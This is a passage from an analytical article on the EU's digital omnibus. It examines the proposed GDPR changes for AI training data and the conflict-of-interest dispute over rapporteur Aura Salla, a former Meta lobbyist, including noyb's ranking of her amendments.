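The methods are harder to reconcile. The EU could force five companies out only by law, through bans or very strict conditions on data and procurement, and it would have to enforce these against the same large legal teams. The op-ed calls for procurement that lets European providers "compete on merit", which means little if their main competitors have to leave. Small firms that run their software on Amazon's servers would also have to move it, which could easily cost them more than the paperwork Salla wants to spare them.

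In July Salla told Rämö that if Meta left Europe, mainly social media influencers would miss it. That may be true of Meta, but American companies control 70 to 80% of the European cloud market, according to The Statesman. Their customers include the banks and hospitals Salla mentions in her op-ed.

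## The data omnibus and the conflict-of-interest dispute

Seven watchdog groups asked Parliament's industry committee, ITRE, to replace Salla as rapporteur for the data omnibus because her former employer, Meta, has a direct stake in it. Meta trains AI on its users' posts.

### What the bill would change for AI developers

The GDPR protects only personal data, so its scope depends on the definition of that term. Suppose a hospital pseudonymises its patient records by replacing names with code numbers, keeps the list that links the two, and gives the records to an AI developer. The European Parliament explains that under the Commission's proposal, the records would no longer count as personal data for a developer that has no means of identifying the patients. The developer could then train a model on them without following the GDPR.

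The Commission said it was taking account of a September 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The member states removed the new definition from their draft in February 2026 and have kept it out since, but their draft of 2 October retained part of the idea. It still let pseudonymised data count as non-personal for some recipients, with extra safeguards, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, published by the German site netzpolitik.org.

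A second change concerns "legitimate interest" as the legal ground for training. A company that relies on consent has to ask each person and leave out everyone who does not agree. With legitimate interest, it can include everyone who does not object, as long as it needs the data and people's rights do not outweigh its interest. A social network with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom ignore such notices, can therefore use far more people's data under legitimate interest than under consent.

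Developers often rely on legitimate interest already, but it is legally disputed whether they may, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's proposed Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that they can. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that Ana Gallego Torres, the Commission's director-general for justice, told MEPs in January that developing AI would not be a legitimate interest "in itself" and that companies would still have to justify each case. The privacy group noyb calls the plan a "free pass". Gallego Torres is right on paper, because the test remains, but regulators might find it harder in practice to reject AI training once the law names it as something that can pass.

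The Council reversed its position on this article within six months. The member states explicitly opposed it in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In October they accepted a version with a right to object, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia had argued that the GDPR should not make special rules for one technology, and Spain had wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data.

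The third change covers sensitive data, such as details of people's health or politics, that developers pick up when they collect text from the internet. The GDPR bans its use unless an exception applies. The Commission proposed an exception, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data that remains in a dataset. Developers could use the data to find and correct bias, or keep it if removing it would take disproportionate effort, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. They would have to minimise such data and stop the model from revealing it.

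The EU's data protection authorities asked for a clearer account of what this exception covers and how it relates to the AI Act, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports. Marina Kaljurand, Salla's co-rapporteur from the civil liberties committee (LIBE), went further at the January hearing, saying that allowing AI systems to process sensitive data to correct bias implied that AI needed fewer safeguards than other uses. The exception would solve a problem for developers, who often cannot find every sensitive sentence in a large dataset. But "disproportionate" is a vague limit, and the larger the dataset, the easier it is to claim that cleaning it would take too much work.

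### How much of the GDPR Salla can shape

ITRE and LIBE share the bill, but Parliament has published no known list dividing the articles between them. Stieffatre described Kaljurand's share as "GDPR/data" and ITRE's as "data", which suggests an informal working division.

The drafts of June 2026 fit that division. Tar (2026) reported on 12 June, in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, that LIBE's own draft would have deleted several of the Commission's proposed relaxations of the GDPR. According to MLex, the joint draft of 25 June largely kept LIBE's safeguards and added rules on data intermediation (connecting organisations that hold data with others that want to use it), the Data Act and cybersecurity. Industry committees typically handle these added subjects, so the additions probably came mainly from Salla's side and the GDPR part mainly from Kaljurand's.

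The joint draft is stricter on privacy than critics of Salla's appointment might have expected. *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), from Austria's economic chamber (WKO), reports that the draft would keep existing data protection standards and set tighter limits on using data for advertising, profiling and AI training. The draft also links simplification to Europe's technological independence, one of Salla's main themes.

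Salla accepted those safeguards for the time being when she put her name to this draft, but she may not have wanted them, since neither rapporteur could publish a joint text without the other. The two still disagreed afterwards. On 1 July, Tar (2026) reported Kaljurand's view that the bill should leave the definition of personal data unchanged. When the rapporteurs presented their draft on 13 July, they signalled that several parts of the Commission's proposal could change (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*).

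### The charges in the open letter

Parliament's appointment of Salla as rapporteur became public on 11 February 2026. On 25 February, seven organisations wrote to ITRE's coordinators, the MEPs who lead each political group's work in the committee, and asked them to withdraw the appointment. The signatories were Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, BLOOM, The Good Lobby, Observatoire des multinationales and SOMO. The full letter appears in *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026).

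The groups object mainly that Salla lobbied EU institutions, including Parliament, on Meta's behalf over privacy rules and is now negotiating changes to the same rules. They add that she led Meta's whole EU lobbying team and that many of her former colleagues still lobby MEPs. By the groups' count, authorities had fined Meta seven times in five years for breaking the GDPR, for a total of €2.6 billion.

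Nobody disputes that Salla did this work. She told Rämö that she used to prepare Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for his meetings with EU commissioners, and that he kept asking her why Europeans were limiting their own companies. Salla recalls this with some detachment and says her American colleagues often understood very little about Europe. Her seniority supports the groups' concern that Meta could have unusually easy access to her, but it does not show that she still acts for the company, which she had left almost three years before her appointment.

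The letter also mentions two meetings between Salla and Meta, in September 2024 and January 2025, both before the Commission proposed the data omnibus. MEPs who work on digital policy regularly meet the companies it affects, so two meetings are weak evidence of special treatment. The groups' point about her former colleagues is stronger, because personal contacts don't depend on formal meetings.

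The groups' most specific charge is that Salla failed to list her work at Meta as a potential conflict in the conflict-of-interest declaration she had to file before starting work on the bill. They say Article 3 of Parliament's code of conduct required her to list it. Vrij Nederland's *Om te kunnen concurreren maakt Europa zichzelf kapot* (2026), a Dutch column by Hans Stegeman published on 2 December, also states that she reported no conflict and adds that she sees none.

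The dispute is therefore about what the code requires. Article 3 describes a conflict as a private interest, such as a family or economic one, that may improperly influence an MEP's work. On a narrow reading, a job that ended in 2023 is no longer an interest, so Salla had nothing to declare. The groups read the article more broadly, so that a senior post at a company with so much at stake is at least a potential conflict. The job was already public, but declaring it could have made ITRE consider openly whether it mattered.

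The groups also accuse Salla of "a repeated history of obscuring potential conflicts of interest". As an example, they say she sold shares in a defence company in April 2025 after the news site Follow the Money had reported on them. According to the letter, she had never listed the shares in her declaration of private interests, and the groups knew of no official investigation. The charge does not concern Meta or data law, but if accurate, it gives the groups a reason to check her other declarations closely.

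The letter also criticizes the Commission's proposed bill. It cites an analysis by two of the letter's signatories, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that the bill closely matched the demands of large technology companies. Salla did not write the proposal, but her critics worry that she would have little reason to resist it.

### How Salla and other MEPs replied

On the day of the letter, Salla denied any bias and said she had filed her transparency declarations correctly, Table.Media reported. After her appointment, she had said her priority was to make EU digital rules "clear, workable" and good for competitiveness "while continuing to protect European people's rights", according to The Brussels Times' *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules*.

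Her denial addresses the charge about the form but only part of the wider objection. A correct declaration discloses an MEP's interests, but it cannot remove habits of thought or friendships that the MEP may bring from a former job. Salla can hardly prove that she has no such bias, though, and her critics would probably not accept any declaration as sufficient.

Sara Matthieu, a Belgian Green who sits on ITRE, backed the call to replace Salla. Matthieu told The Brussels Times that it was "unacceptable" to put a former Meta lobbyist in charge of privacy rules that Meta had fought for years. Yvan Verougstraete, a Belgian liberal and one of ITRE's vice-chairs, agreed that the appointment raised "legitimate questions" but thought Salla's experience could be "an asset". He argued that someone who knows the platforms' strategies from the inside can anticipate them and regulate better. He also pointed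 out that other MEPs would debate and amend the text.

Verougstraete's argument is serious, because few MEPs know how a large platform prepares its case against a law. But that knowledge helps the public only if Salla uses it against her former employer's position when that position conflicts with the public interest. Verougstraete said it was up to her to demonstrate this and called for "extra vigilance" in the meantime.

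The EPP declined to comment to The Brussels Times, and Meta did not answer. The article lists the delay to the AI Act among the plans in the "Digital Omnibus", although that delay was part of the AI omnibus. ITRE's coordinators have published no known reply to the letter. Salla kept the post, and in October she and Kaljurand were still working through more than 1,500 amendments from other MEPs, according to Stroebele Romero.

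### Salla's amendments in the privacy ranking

In its October ranking, noyb scored each MEP by subtracting the number of amendments it thought would lower privacy protection from the number it thought would raise it. Salla's score of -35 was the eighth lowest. The table uses figures from GDPR-OMNIBUS to compare her score with those of three other members of her group and with two group totals.

| | Lower privacy | No effect on score | Raise privacy | Score | Share that lower privacy |
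|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aura Salla | 43 | 43 | 8 | -35 | 46% |
| Axel Voss (EPP) | 76 | 26 | 9 | -67 | 68% |
| Oliver Schenk (EPP) | 52 | 25 | 0 | -52 | 68% |
| Arba Kokalari (EPP) | 29 | 10 | 1 | -28 | 73% |
| EPP group | 248 | 100 | 24 | -224 | 67% |
| Social democrats (S&D) | 25 | 105 | 37 | +12 | 15% |

The score depends heavily on how many amendments an MEP signs. Kokalari, who led on the AI omnibus, scores better than Salla only because she signed fewer, although a much larger share of hers would lower privacy. Several MEPs have identical figures, which suggests that noyb counts a shared amendment once for every person who signed it. The score also gives a small wording change the same weight as the removal of an important right. Noyb campaigns against much of the bill, so it is not a neutral judge, and its chairman, Max Schrems, presented the ranking as a way to show who works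 "on behalf of big tech".

The joint draft largely kept the GDPR's safeguards, so many of the 43 amendments that noyb marks as lowering privacy are probably changes Salla wanted but could not get Kaljurand to accept. This supports the critics who expected her to push for a weaker GDPR.

The figures give less support to the claim that she does so because of Meta. All seven MEPs with lower scores also belong to the EPP, and the share of Salla's amendments that would lower privacy is well below the group's. The party's general line could explain her amendments without any loyalty to a former employer. When only a leaked draft of the proposal was available, Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* already named her among MEPs who wanted to reopen the GDPR. The EPP may well have picked her because she agreed with the party.

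### Where Salla and Meta want different things

Salla's public statements match Meta's interests on some points and clash with them on others. At a Financial Times event in Brussels on 1 October, she called for real deregulation and said Europe would never have leading technology companies unless it allowed them to use data, according to Stroebele Romero. She accused the social democrats and other MEPs of not wanting to change the GDPR at all. The day before, Kaljurand had said she would not compromise on data protection and could not imagine Europe becoming more competitive by eroding it.

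At the same event Salla said that European data should be part of the EU's trade talks with the United States, so that American companies could not use it without paying. She would prefer that the data stay in Europe and that European companies use it. Meta would be unlikely to ask for either, and her call in May to "get rid of" Meta and four other American companies was even more hostile.

But the two parts of Salla's plan would not take effect together. A GDPR article on legitimate interest would apply to every company, so Meta could use it as soon as it became law. Charging American companies for data would need a separate agreement with Washington or another EU law, and neither exists. If Salla secures the GDPR change but makes no progress on trade, Meta will gain from her work, whatever her motives.

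Meta has had other ways to influence the bill. In March its chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, Martin Ruby, emailed a Danish official asking to talk, after hearing that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals. The email, from an investigation by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, appears in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026). Duffy argues that many of the industry's central demands are in the text that the Council later approved. The provisions Meta wanted could therefore return without Salla's help, although a match between a company's demands and a law doesn't prove that lobbying caused it, either in the Council or in Salla's case.

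The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on 21 October. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though not all for the same reasons. Germany had wanted a study of the bill's effects first and had also tried to exempt many companies from the GDPR altogether. Estonia had opposed the special rule for AI.

Parliament's internal market committee is due to vote on its opinion on 10 November, according to MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker*. KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that, and Salla will have to defend Parliament's text against governments that may be closer to her on training data than her co-rapporteur is.
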